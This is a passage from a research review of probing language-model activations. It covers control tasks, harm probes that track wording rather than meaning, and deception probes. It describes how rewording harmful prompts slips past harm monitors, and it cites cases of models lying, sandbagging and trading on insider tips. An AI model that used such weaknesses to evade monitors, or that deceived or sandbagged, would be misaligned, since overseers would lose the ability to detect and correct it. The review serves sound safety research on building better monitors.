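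Processing can also create usable information. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a reply is deceptive when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes a new entry that is 1 in exactly those cases, a linear probe can read it and the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

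A neural probe could extract the full bit from either layer, so a figure for usable information means little unless the paper specifies which predictors it allowed. Allowing only linear predictors is a guess about what information the rest of the network can use, and the later layers of a transformer are not linear.

The starting uncertainty also has to reflect how often each answer is correct. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, makes a similar subtraction on 191 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was A or B in 141 of them and C or D in 50, so the starting uncertainty was 1.83 bits. Assuming four equally likely answers would have made it 2 bits and added 0.17 bits to every result.

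### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of finding a good probe in their measure. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens her message, but Bob needs the probe too, and getting it to him takes more bits.

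In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. After each block, she and Bob train identical probes on everything sent so far, and she uses the result to encode the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

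Sending the labels for 1,000 replies, each marked honest or deceptive, takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose the labels are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500, and that at one layer the probe learns fast, so the number of bits per label falls from 1 in the first block to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the others. The total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 50 = 260 bits. At another layer the blocks take 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.3 bits per label, and the total is 100 + 100 + 240 + 150 = 590 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 replies might be equally accurate at both layers, but the probe learned the distinction from far fewer examples at the first of these layers.

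A second version prices the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the description length of the probe's weights, measured by how far their distribution after training (β) has moved from the one agreed beforehand (α). The second is the average description length of the labels given those weights. Voita and Titov found that the two versions gave similar results.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a larger neural probe. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a longer description length, taking 302 kilobits to send compared with 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter description length.

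Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another tagging experiment, replacing ELMo's trained upper layers with random ones lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Description length ranks ELMo's two layers in the same order as accuracy does. The real tags take 96 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 115 from the second. The second layer does better relative to the random tags, whose code is 6.2 times as long as the code for the real tags, compared with 5.4 times for the first layer. So the tags are easier to extract from the first layer, and the second layer's lead in selectivity depends on how hard the control task is with its representations. Plain code length is more direct evidence for a claim about how accessible a property is.

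### When the two baselines disagree

To avoid using a separate probe, Li and colleagues put a prefix of 200 trained vectors before GPT-2's input, kept the model's own weights fixed, and had GPT-2 produce the tag. The prefix reached 94.28% accuracy on real tags, slightly more than a neural probe. But it also scored 74.48% on the control task, so its selectivity, the standard Hewitt and Liang proposed, was only 19.8. This was the lowest of the three methods, compared with 24.4 for the neural probe and 40.8 for a linear one.

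The prefix did best on the untrained baseline, where lower accuracy is better. On a GPT-2 with random weights, it got 13.1% of real tags right, barely more than guessing the same tag every time, while the two probes got 47.9% and 38.8%.

To find out why, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random GPT-2. The prefix's accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. If the prefix had been memorising the random tags on its own, it should have been able to do so with any network. The probes' control scores fell too, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the neural probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear one. So a control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, as the ELMo table already suggested.

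This weakens the case against the prefix, but it doesn't show that the prefix learns little by itself. A prefix works by steering the network's own processing, and a random network may have nothing to steer. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the noise in a random model may hinder learning. The low score on random weights may therefore be due more to the broken network than to any limit on what the prefix can learn.

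### Adapting the controls to current probes

Giving each word a random label suits probes for properties of individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still uses such labels when it probes Pythia models for parts of speech and similar properties. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea to whole sentences. This matters for a deception monitor, which has to classify whole replies.

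Many researchers now use shuffled labels as a control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way label describing the evidence that a model had retrieved. Accuracy on the real labels ranged from 69% to 91%, depending on the model, while accuracy on the shuffled labels averaged 33.2%, which is chance. This control can expose a leak between training and test data. But shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that memorizes its training data well would score at chance. "Selectivity" then means little more than accuracy above chance and no longer measures what Hewitt and Liang designed it to measure.

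A better control tests for a shortcut that the probe might actually take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied the activation at each step of a model's written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 across 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B.

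Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by working out how far along the chain an activation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered label:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position in the chain one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by recognising the position, just as the original control task requires it to recognise the word.
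- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still profit from knowing the position, but not from anything else about the activation.

The control probes averaged 0.615 and 0.552, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284 (in AUROC, not percentage points of accuracy). Position alone therefore explains only a small part of the result. The controls also revealed a failure on a task about judging causes, where the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.524 and selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042. Neither control would detect a probe that relied on the token itself, for instance on whether it was a digit.

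Researchers can also use a control to decide which results to exclude. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained neural probes to predict a model's answers to simple questions, and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, six probes scored above 82% by exploiting how often each answer occurs. Nadaf detected this with the control task and discarded those results.

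*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) scored probes for numerical properties with a ratio instead of a difference. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled values. When a neural probe predicted the coordinates of cities, BERT's activations scored 0.479 and the much older Word2Vec word vectors scored 0.666. This score makes results comparable but can make them look better than they are, since average errors in the coordinate tests were still around 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

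### What a high selectivity supports

High selectivity supports the claim that a probe of this kind could not have done so well through the sort of memorisation the control labels required, and that the activations must have contributed something more. It does not show what they contributed, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

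The first probe on the car dealer's chatbot detected the phrase "drives like new". If the researchers shuffle the labels across conversations and train a control probe on them, it will score about 50%, so the original probe's selectivity will be close to the maximum of 50 points. To measure how well wording alone predicts the labels, they could train a text-only baseline, a classifier given the words but not the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses such a classifier alongside its shuffled-label control for this reason.

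A selective probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value for some linguistic property. Knowing the property could not help the models with their task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. (Probe selectivity is different from intervention selectivity, which measures how little an edit to the activations disturbs other properties.)

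## Do harm probes track meaning or wording?

Developers train harm probes to recognise requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Harmful requests usually differ from ordinary ones in vocabulary and phrasing as well as in meaning, so a probe could tell them apart by wording alone. Researchers have four ways to check:

- They can train a text-only baseline on the same prompts. If it does as well as the probe, the result gives no reason to credit the probe with anything beyond wording.
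- They can change the meaning and keep the form, so that "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". A probe that follows meaning should stop flagging the prompt.
- They can keep the meaning and change the form by paraphrasing. The verdict should then stay the same.
- They can write harmless text with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A probe that follows meaning should let it through.

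These designs catch different shortcuts. A baseline measures how well wording alone can identify harm, while the other three test what a particular probe responds to. A pure keyword detector would pass the bread test, because the keyword is absent, but it would flag the Python question as harmful.

### Near-perfect accuracy on familiar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used versions of all four. They studied seven chat models: Gemma 3 at 4B and 27B parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 72B. Their probes were support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The probes took as input the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. The harmful prompts came from seven public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from four, including Alpaca and Dolly, two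 collections of everyday instructions.

When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy exceeded 98%. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes still correctly classified 79% to 95% of Dolly's harmless prompts. But they detected at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and sometimes detected almost none. Larger models did not help. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench.

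The text-only baselines were naive Bayes classifiers trained on counts of single words, word pairs and word triples. On familiar datasets, they scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, so wording was nearly enough to tell the datasets apart. That doesn't prove the probes relied on wording, since a probe that followed meaning would also have scored close to 100%. When the baseline and the probe both score this high, only editing the prompts can distinguish the two explanations.

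### Reading the cleaned prompts

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace dangerous words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. Probes trained on the original prompts fell to between 8% and 37% accuracy on the reworded ones, across 24 combinations of model and training data.

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a probe should classify them as benign. A probe on Gemma 3 4B scored 24.4% on cleaned AdvBench prompts, which means it wrongly flagged the other 75.6%. The probes still flagged prompts at a high rate after cleaning, so the table's caption is wrong to describe them as maintaining high accuracy.

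Wang and colleagues add to the confusion by predicting that a probe that understood harm would do much worse on the cleaned prompts. That prediction makes sense only if "malicious" counts as the right answer. On that reading, the probe flagged just 24.4% of the cleaned prompts and passed the test. Their next experiment rules this reading out. GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, which remained harmless, and accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues say the probes now correctly identified the prompts as benign.

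The results fit into a table of how often the probes raised the alarm:

| | Phrased like the harmful training prompts | Phrased differently |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly always | 0–43% (unseen datasets) |
| Harmless | 63–92% (cleaned) | 0–17% (cleaned, then paraphrased) |

If the probes followed meaning, their figures would be similar across each row, but they are much closer to being similar down each column. The top right cell is the weakest evidence, because it comes from probes trained on other harmful datasets and uses different requests by different writers. Paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would have made a cleaner test, but Wang and colleagues report paraphrases only of harmless prompts. Some of the cleaned prompts may also have been odd, because GPT-4o was told to use words that sound or look like the originals and was given "lauder clothes" as an example replacement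 for "launder money".

The probes responded to vocabulary as well as phrasing. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe counterparts. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts as harmful.

### Why a failed probe does not show a missing encoding

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that "probing representations" mainly capture shallow patterns. Their experiments support this claim about the probes, but do not show that the models lack an encoding of harm, because a probe can capture mainly shallow patterns even when the activations encode harm perfectly.

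Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 3 for prompts phrased like AdvBench and 0 for prompts phrased like Alpaca. In training, every harmful prompt has the activation (1, 3) and every harmless one (0, 0). The boundary with the widest gap runs halfway between these points, which amounts to this rule:

flag the prompt if (first entry) + 3 × (second entry) is above 5.

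The training prompts score either 10 or 0, so training accuracy is 100%. A cleaned prompt is harmless but phrased like AdvBench, so its activation is (0, 3), its score is 9, and the probe flags it. A harmful request worded differently has the activation (1, 0) and a score of 1, so the probe misses it. A paraphrased harmless prompt scores 0 and passes. These results match the pattern in the table, even though the first entry of the activation alone would have classified every prompt correctly. The probe put more weight on phrasing because phrasing separated the training classes by a wider gap, and this weighting caused no errors on the training data.

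The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' plot of the activations, where they found that harmful and cleaned prompts clustered together. They made the plot with principal component analysis, which shows the directions along which the data vary most. If phrasing varies more than harm, as in the example, the plot will show differences in phrasing.

Wang and colleagues offer evidence that the models can recognise harm. When they asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts, depending on model and dataset. They conclude that current probing methods are at fault, not the models' comprehension. That is plausible, but the reported test covered only Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. It did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the models could also have judged many prompts correctly by noticing alarming words.

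Asking a model to classify an input may also change what a probe can detect in its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin its reply by classing the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of that instruction and tested each probe on datasets left out of its training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Averaged over nine datasets, the gain was 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe already did well. Instructions with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped nearly as much on Llama and Gemma. These results show that a probe's failure on unfamiliar data depends partly on where and when researchers read the activations, though David and Fomin do not claim that their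 probes detect true harmfulness.

### A shifted threshold or a lost signal?

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. A low figure can mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, or that all the scores have shifted down. Suppose the threshold is 5, three harmful prompts from a new dataset score 2, 3 and 4, and three harmless ones score −1, 0 and 1. The probe flags none of the harmful prompts, although its AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 1.5 would classify every prompt correctly.

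A shifted threshold can't fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. Those Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly is at most 0.898 and could be as low as 0. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts.

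Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested a probe's threshold separately from its ranking of prompts. He trained probes for four models on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The same probes still ranked the toxic prompts above ordinary Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.944, so the catch rate alone understates how well they separate the two.

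However, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.84 against the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The threshold had shifted, and the probes were also much worse at distinguishing these prompts from harmful ones. A high AUROC against Alpaca is weak evidence that the probes track meaning, since almost any sign of a sensitive topic would produce it.

None of this helps a monitor that is already running. Its operator has to set the threshold before the new attacks arrive, so a probe that would detect them only at a different threshold still misses them.

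### Better-matched training data

If the training data caused the failures, data in which wording predicts harm less well should reduce them. XSTest provides such data, because its unsafe prompts use the same alarming words as its safe ones. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is the counterpart of the question about Python. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt that he had left out of its training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. His best text-only baseline, using sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728, and one using single words reached 0.679. The probe beat the character baseline on every held-out group for all four models.

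These probes therefore picked up something that the text classifiers missed. Much of the advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, where the margin over text shrank from between 0.15 and 0.20 to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with at most 3% of Alpaca instructions. Training on XSTest had not taught them to separate the appearance of harm from harm itself. (OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the disagreements may be errors in the labels. XSTest's labels record what a model should refuse, which need not be the same thing as harm.)

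Training on more varied data is another remedy. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets and tested probes on each one after training them on the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, this approach caught 90.8% of AdvBench, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had caught 41.7% at best. The improvement on HarmBench was smaller, from 29.0% to 42.8%, though reading the activation at a later token raised the detection rate to 65%. The two studies also used different classifiers, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

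Even with this variety, the overall AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training data include prompts from every dataset, to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the last layer's activations with 89.1% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so for their prompts, identifying the dataset was enough to determine the label. But the drop also appeared on datasets with both kinds of prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to be dataset shortcuts, the AUROC barely changed, and he does not claim that they caused the gap.

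The most direct remedy is to train the probe on harmless examples that match the harmful ones in everything but the harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It pairs each training attack with a "clean twin" that has the same position and tool output but no attack. With the classifier unchanged, the share of clean twins wrongly flagged in testing fell from 59% to 17%, and the AUROC for attacks against their twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98.

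In applications that were new to the probe, false alarms on clean twins fell from 39% to 6%, but AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and detection of plain-text attacks fell from 89% to 58%. This suggests that much of the apparent improvement in these applications came from the probe flagging fewer inputs overall, as it would with a higher threshold.

*The Illusion of Intent* also reports that paired training helped in a pilot study with prompts that shared vocabulary but differed in intent. More strikingly, it reports that the AUROC of standard probes dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. That is far worse than guessing, so the edit must have reversed the cues that the probes relied on rather than just deleting them.

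### Wording persists through the layers

One might hope to escape wording by probing deeper layers, on the view that a network processes words first and meaning later. Wang and colleagues found similar failures in the first, middle and last layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked at every layer, without training a probe for any particular concept. They used sets of three sentences: an anchor *a*, a paraphrase *p* that keeps its meaning, and a distractor *d* that shares most of its words but means something else. A layer succeeds on a set if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

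distance(a, p) < min{distance(a, d), distance(p, d)}

Failures occurred at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the upper half of the layers. Models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but they still struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

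Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the token at each position. These did worst around the middle of the network, where the distractors also caused the most failures. So the influence of shared wording can be strong even where individual words are hard to decode. Meaning was no easier to decode in these middle layers, since performance on many semantic tasks dipped there too.

This study is evidence about the overall arrangement of activations, but it does not settle what a probe could find. In the two-entry example, the harmful prompt at (1, 3) is 3 units from its paraphrase at (1, 0) but only 1 unit from the cleaned prompt at (0, 3). It fails the distance test even though the first entry tracks harm perfectly. Distance depends on every direction, whereas a probe trained on suitable data can ignore most of them.

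### What a margin over text supports

A probe that beats a text-only baseline supports a partial claim, as a study of tool use illustrates. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 user queries to predict what each query requires of an AI agent. Each query had three labels: whether the agent must fetch outside information (Source), whether it must process that information (Transformation), and whether it must change something in the world, for example by making a booking (World Effect).

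To test for shortcuts, they wrote 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of these questions. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", says that it lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title hints at a live inventory, but the answer is already in the query. The baselines were a classifier on words and word pairs, another that added character sequences, and a third on sentence embeddings from E5, a separate neural network. These are the percentages of misleading queries that each method got right on the label in question, with the probe reading Llama 3.1 8B:

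| | Source | Transformation | World Effect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 61.04 | 44.29 | 79.45 | 61.82 |
| Words and characters | 64.94 | 44.29 | 76.71 | 62.27 |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.84 | 55.71 | 75.34 | 62.27 |
| Probe | 72.73 | 67.14 | 97.26 | 79.09 |

The probe beat the best baseline by 16.8 percentage points. This supports the claim that a linear probe can extract something about a query's requirements from these activations that three particular text classifiers, trained on the same queries, did not extract from the words. This is a stronger finding than decodability alone.

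The size of the margin depends on the baseline. For Transformation, the probe leads the word classifier by 22.9 points but the sentence embeddings by only 11.4. The strongest baseline also differs from label to label. If one takes the best for each, the text classifiers get 147 of the 220 queries right instead of 137. The probe gets 174, so its lead shrinks to 12.3 points. (Choosing the winners after seeing the results favours the baselines a little.)

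No choice of baseline isolates wording. A word counter ignores word order, so a probe might beat it by recognising phrases. Sentence embeddings capture some meaning, so subtracting their score removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. These embeddings also respond to shared words, as Rizwan and colleagues found with other embedding models. As Pimentel and colleagues argued, the activations hold no more information about the labels than the text does. The probe's margin over the baseline therefore measures only how much easier that information is to extract from the activations than from the words, for the classifiers the researchers chose.

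The probe got 37 more queries right than the best baseline, a gap of 16.8 points. This gap doesn't show what share of the probe's accuracy comes from meaning. The two need not have succeeded on the same queries, so the probe may have been right on anywhere from 37 to all 83 of the queries the baseline missed. Where both were right, the probe may have used wording, meaning or both.

The margin also depends on how misleading the queries are. When Choo and colleagues required all three labels to be correct, the Llama probe scored 94.0% on 920 ordinary queries, 8.0 points above the best baseline. On the misleading queries it scored only 60.5%, but its lead grew to 21.8 points because the baselines fell further. Similarly, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports near-perfect probes for what a speaker intends in two designs, but with different margins. A word-counting classifier scored 0.48,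 which is chance, in one design and 0.69 in the other, where the words revealed more about the speaker's intent.

Choo and colleagues also gave the models four examples and asked them to classify the ordinary queries in words. Llama got all three labels right for 68.0% of the queries, 26 percentage points below the probe. This reverses the pattern in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the models answered correctly in cases where the probes failed. The gap doesn't show that Llama could never have stated the labels, because the probe learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the prompt contained only four. Llama's wrong answers also don't show that its activations lacked the information.

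## What do deception probes detect?

A harm probe may respond to the phrasing of harmful prompts instead of the harm. Deception probes carry the same risk and several others, because a lie rarely comes alone. Suppose a probe gives a high score to the used-car chatbot when it hides the gearbox fault. The probe could be responding to any of five things:

- the instruction to hide the fault
- the topic, since the conversation is about something a seller would rather not mention
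- the falsehood of the reply
- the type of deception, such as concealment as opposed to bluffing
- the intent to make the customer believe something false

All five are present in that conversation, so researchers can't use a high score on it to tell them apart. They need cases in which only some are present.

### Probes trained on instructions to lie

The AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and probed Llama 3.3 70B. Their main training method was this:

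1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply.
2. Do this twice. One copy follows a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. The other follows a prompt that says "deceptive" instead.
3. Ignore the last five tokens, so that the reply breaks off at a point like "The blue whale is the" and could still end truthfully or falsely.
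4. Record the activations at layer 22 of 80 and train a linear probe to tell which prompt came first.

To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores over its tokens.

A text-only baseline given only the replies would score exactly 0.5, because the two copies are identical. Few harm probes controlled for wording this tightly. But the system prompts still differ, and attention carries information from them into the reply's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped that the difference between the two copies' activations would represent the model's intent to finish the sentence deceptively. However, the labels record only which prompt preceded the reply, and the training data contains no actual lying.

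The test scenarios were much richer than the unfinished trivia the probe was trained on. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another set tests sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A third, Roleplaying, casts the model as characters with a reason to lie, and the probe's AUROC there was 0.964. It is impressive that the probe transfers to such scenarios at all. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn, in a passage that *The Truth Was Never Gone* quotes, that the probe's score depends partly on whether "the scenario [is] deception related" and not only on whether the reply is deceptive.

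Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated the training design on Llama 3.1 8B and tested five probes on two sets that separate the situation from the reply. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples have the same question and answer, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this set. In Roleplaying, where the situation and question stay the same and only the answer differs, the best probe scored 0.706.

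The most specific claim these 8B results support is that the probes detect the situation the prompt sets up. They are weak evidence that the probes detect falsehood in a reply. The original probe may do better, since its score of 0.964 on Roleplaying would be hard to explain by topic alone if that dataset's honest and deceptive answers came from the same scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio suspect the larger model accounts for the difference, but they did not run their own probes on it.

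### Honest text that resembles deception

Gupta and colleagues took two of the original Llama 3.3 70B probes, one trained on the instructed pairs and one on Roleplaying, and gave them replies that contain signs of deception but deceive nobody. In the sarcasm test, for instance, the model calls the Mona Lisa an "utterly-unknown masterpiece". In the recital test, it plays an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Gupta and colleagues labelled every reply honest, so each alarm is a false positive:

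| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% (both probes) |
| Visiting alien, paraphrase, translation | below 36% (both probes) |
| Medieval peasant | 4% (instructed pairs), 96% (Roleplaying) |

Neither probe can be detecting intent to deceive, at least at the thresholds used. Both flagged nearly all replies in which an actor recites a lie to a scene partner, and the actor has no intent to deceive. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, factual errors or deception as a topic.

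None of these explanations fits all the results in the table for the probe trained on instructed pairs. The probe mostly did not flag the alien or the peasant, though both are role-play. It flagged the peasant only 4% of the time, even though the peasant says false things, such as that the human eye can see evil spirits. The paraphrase and translation prompts describe a deceptive scenario in detail, so a pure topic detector should have flagged most of them.

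This probe may instead respond when a speaker says something they know to be false. That reading fits better because it covers sarcasm, the game and the student's excuse, but excludes the peasant, who believes in the spirits, and the translator, who only passes on someone else's words. The alien may have told the truth, since in the one alien reply that Gupta and colleagues print, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

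This is a guess made after seeing the results, and the tests differ in other ways. The translations are in Spanish, and the paraphrases are surrounded by polite commentary that could dilute an average over tokens. The Roleplaying probe doesn't fit the pattern, because it flagged 96% of the peasant's replies. The most specific claim the results support about that probe is that it responds to something common in role-play or false statements.

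A higher threshold would reduce the alarms, but these tests do not show how many real lies the probes would then miss.

### When two labels agree in training

A probe can satisfy every check on its training distribution and still leave open what it learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

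| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the labels for the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained on those trials to predict one is also trained to predict the other. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the secret bit is *a*, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − *a*.

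In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit. One might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. But the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and a new probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the secret bit perfectly. The bit was therefore still decodable. (The new probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.)

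Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow. The ally-trained probes on two other reward-trained models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret bit on rival trials. On Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained with different system prompts both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" can alias in the same way. If a model always obeys, it lies exactly when told to, and nobody can learn from its behaviour which of the two a probe detects. Real models are less consistent. Let *h* be the share of trials on which the model lies under an honest instruction and *d* the share on which it lies under a deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree at the rate

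agreement = ½ × [(1 − *h*) + *d*].

Take a model that lies on 10% of trials when told to be honest and on 70% when told to deceive. In 100 trials of each kind, the labels agree on 90 honest-instruction trials, where it tells the truth, and on 70 deceptive-instruction trials, where it lies. That makes 160 out of 200:

½ × [(1 − 0.1) + 0.7] = 0.8.

The formula assumes that every answer is either a lie or the truth and that following the deceptive instruction means lying. In the game, Llama 3.1 8B lied at rates of 0.118 and 0.688, which gives an agreement of 0.785. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B followed the standard instructions every time, which gives an agreement of 1.

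The trials on which the labels disagree are the useful ones for finding out what the probe learned. If the labels agree on 80% of trials, a researcher needs about 125 trials to get 25 disagreements. At 99% agreement she needs about 2,500, and at 100% she can't get any. An obedient model produces the cleanest training data but the fewest of these trials.

The formula gives 0.5 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructed pairs, because the inserted replies are true under both instructions. This value doesn't mean that the training data separate the two labels. The data contain no lies, so a probe can't learn from them to distinguish lying from having been told to lie. Only the tests can show that such a probe detects more than an instruction.

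In the one-letter guessing game, the probes didn't reliably track whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines trials in which the model was told to deceive but sometimes told the truth anyway. Every trial includes the instruction, so a probe can do well only by tracking what the model does next. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough lies and truthful answers to compare, and the probes' AUROCs for lying were 0.607 and 0.080. The game is very different from insider trading, so this result doesn't refute the original probes. It supports the narrower claim that training on instruction pairs can produce a probe that detects only the instruction.

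### Why intent is so hard to test

To test for intent, researchers need replies that they can confidently label as intentional deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have such replies. Chughtai also worked on the original probes.

Strategic deception here means a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, but a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing what the listener seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour changes too. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may, like the dog, only have learned to link the name with wrong answers.

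Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, describing its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK's rules would count the reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction written on request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would. The model may likewise treat the whole trading bot scenario as role-play.

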